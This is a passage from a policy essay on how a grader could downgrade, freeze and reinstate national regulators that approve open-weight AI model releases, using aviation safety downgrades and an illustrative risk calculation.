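### Getting the grade back

A downgraded regulator should be able to ask for a reassessment when it is ready. The FAA's 2022 policy also offered the regulator a plan listing what to correct, which would help if the plan required results rather than promises like those India made in 2009.

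The grader could give the regulator several AI models, some of which it had trained to have a hidden dangerous ability, and see whether the regulator's evaluators, including new recruits, could identify those models. Finding them would be better evidence than a staffing plan or a list of filled posts. The regulator could then regain the lower bands first, and the top band after perhaps a year of sound decisions.

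The regulator should also retest the models it approved while it was weak, as EU authorities must when they remove an AI certifier. It could refuse any that were still unpublished. For published models, it could at least warn hosting sites and the people most likely to be attacked.

### What the timing is worth: an illustrative calculation

Suppose a regulator approves six open-weight releases a year and, once it weakens, one in ten of its approvals is wrong. That comes to 0.6 wrong approvals a year, or 0.05 a month. These figures are invented to compare the rules and are not predictions.

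The grader audits once a year, so a decline that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for six months on average. The later steps follow India's timeline. The FAA began its audit nine months after ICAO's first finding, according to the Lok Sabha's *Safety Standards in Civil Aviation* (2014), and downgraded India 13 months after that finding.

If wrong releases happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

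| Rule | Months exposed | Expected wrong releases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals count until the downgrade | 6 + 13 = 19 | 0.95 | 61% |
| Freeze when the reassessment starts | 6 + 9 = 15 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Freeze at the first finding | 6 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Freeze at the first finding, with a three-month hold | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0.15 | 14% |

A freeze that waits for the formal reassessment achieves little, because most of India's 13 months had already passed by then. Freezing at the first finding removes more than two-thirds of the expected harm. When drafting a rule, choosing the event that starts the freeze therefore matters more than deciding to have one.

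The last row slightly overstates the hold's benefit. If an audit comes one month after the decline, a three-month hold can prevent only one month of wrong releases. Accounting for this raises the expected number of wrong releases from 0.15 to 0.17.

The results depend heavily on the invented figures. Six releases a year may be too low, since Meta alone published two open-weight models between August and October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. With twelve approvals a year, the chance in the first row rises to 85 per cent. If instead only one approval in fifty is wrong, it falls to 17 per cent. The order of the four rules stays the same in either case.

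More frequent checks help more than anything else. With an audit every five years, the decline would go unnoticed for 30 months on average, and even a freeze at the first finding would leave a 78 per cent chance of a wrong release. If the grader instead reviewed staffing, access and override figures every three months, and had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the decline each time, the expected number of wrong releases with the same freeze would be about 0.11. This is lower than with a yearly audit that never misses anything.

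### The cost of freezing sound regulators

Early freezes will often fall on sound regulators. Take ten regulators of the same size, nine sound and one weak, which matches the 90 per cent of countries in Category 1 in 2022. Suppose that in a given year warning signs always appear at the weak regulator but also at one in five of the sound ones. The grader would then impose an average of 2.8 freezes, of which 1.8, or nearly two-thirds, would fall on sound regulators. If two-thirds of the regulators were weak, as in the FAA's first assessments, only one freeze in eleven would fall on a sound regulator.

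A six-month freeze holds up three releases, by three months each on average, so the 1.8 mistaken freezes would cause about 16 months of delay across all the releases. Sound models approved by the weak regulator would be delayed too. In 13 months it would approve nearly six of them, along with the 0.65 it approves wrongly. If each sound model needed six months to get approval elsewhere, that would add about 35 months, for a total of around 50.

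A three-month hold on all 60 releases that the ten regulators approve in a year adds 180 months of delay. On these figures, the hold causes more than three times as much delay as the early freeze and prevents less than a quarter as many wrong releases. This is a strong reason to hold only the most capable models. If one release in ten is in the top band, the delay falls to 18 months a year, and the hold still covers the releases most likely to do serious harm.

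This analysis doesn't establish how many months of delay are justified to prevent one wrong release. A model that writes slightly better spam might justify no delay, while one that helps somebody build a biological weapon would justify far more than the total above.

### Punishment before proof

A freeze stops a developer from publishing because of unproven doubts about somebody else. In the United States, this could raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. One model for such protections is Freedman v. Maryland (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed film censors to hold back a film only briefly before a court reviewed the decision.

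A drafter should take the same approach by requiring written reasons at the start of the freeze, a fixed end date and a quick route to a judge. The objection is then much weaker for highly capable models, because a developer can still publish after a six-month delay but cannot withdraw weights once they are published. A regulator that is only under suspicion could also keep its authority over models in the lowest band, and its approvals of those models could carry a public warning like the asterisk that the FAA proposed in 2024.

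### Political misuse

A government could start a reassessment to slow a rival's AI industry. Suspicion of this motive would be strongest in the most important cases because, as Hedlin notes, most capable open-weight models are Chinese. If American officials froze approvals by a Chinese regulator, Beijing would see a trade measure, regardless of the evidence.

Pressure against a freeze may be more common. The Manhattan Institute wants more American open releases so that Chinese models do not dominate the market, and a government that agreed would not welcome a freeze on its own regulator. Officials can misuse a scheme by never acting, which leaves less evidence than a freeze.

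Published triggers help with both kinds of misuse, because outsiders can see when a listed event happened and nothing followed. A freeze should also require agreement from evaluators from at least two countries, including one with no large AI company. Such countries may have few experts, but they could hire them from elsewhere.

### Countries that do not want recognition

A downgrade influences a government only if it wants the grade, and Russia in 2022 did not. A country that stays outside the AI scheme can let its developers publish any model weights, and people in member countries can download them.

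Members would still have some control over the businesses such a developer depends on, including large hosting sites, cloud companies and chip suppliers. That would slow the spread of a dangerous model but not stop it, because a determined user needs only one copy.

Non-member countries also limit how strict members can be. If a non-member publishes a model with certain abilities, holding back a similar model from a member country for three months protects hardly anyone and loses its developer customers. Assessing marginal risk consistently would then put the member's model in the lowest band. The least careful country able to build strong models would in effect set the threshold for everyone. This is the most serious of the four objections, and better grading does not answer it, because the non-members able to build strong models would have to join.

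### Slow grading in a fast field

India's last completed assessment took 18 months. In that time, open-weight models could overtake the closed models available when the assessment began. A grade based on how well the regulator tested last year's models might mean little by the time the grader published it.

Graders could work faster partly by asking narrower questions, as ICAO did in 2022, when its Russia case took only 79 days. A grader could ask whether a regulator had full access to the last five models it approved, and expect an answer within weeks. Testing whether the regulator finds planted dangers would also give a quick result, and the grader could update those dangers as models improve.

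Still, the grader needs people who understand the newest models, and it must compete for them with regulators and developers. If it cannot hire them, it will only be able to check documents, and its grades will be a better measure of how well organised a regulator is than of whether it can find a dangerous ability in a model.

### Where one wrong approval is enough

The strictest rule in the calculation still leaves a 14 per cent chance that a weakening regulator lets a wrong release through. A second check that independently catches half of the mistakes would cut the chance to about 7 per cent. That might be acceptable if the typical wrong release made fraud a little easier, but it would not be for a model that could help a small group start a pandemic.

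Good regulators also make mistakes. Suppose the ten regulators are all sound and wrongly approve one release in a hundred. With 60 releases a year, that means an average of 0.6 wrong approvals a year and a 45 per cent chance of at least one. Even a perfect grading scheme would not change that risk, because all ten regulators would deserve their grades.

For models with the most dangerous abilities, one regulator's approval should not be enough, whatever that regulator's grade. The drafter could require several regulators to agree after separate tests, or forbid publication of the weights and allow only hosted access. The three-zone framework suspends releases in its red zone until a new evaluation.

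Requiring regulators to agree reduces errors only to the extent that their blind spots differ, so a ban on publishing weights is the safer rule where a single mistake could kill very large numbers of people. The ban has a serious drawback, because researchers and small firms, most of whom would never misuse a model, would lose access to models they could study and adapt. The list of abilities that trigger the ban should therefore be short, and the members should have to renew it every year, with test results that justify each entry.
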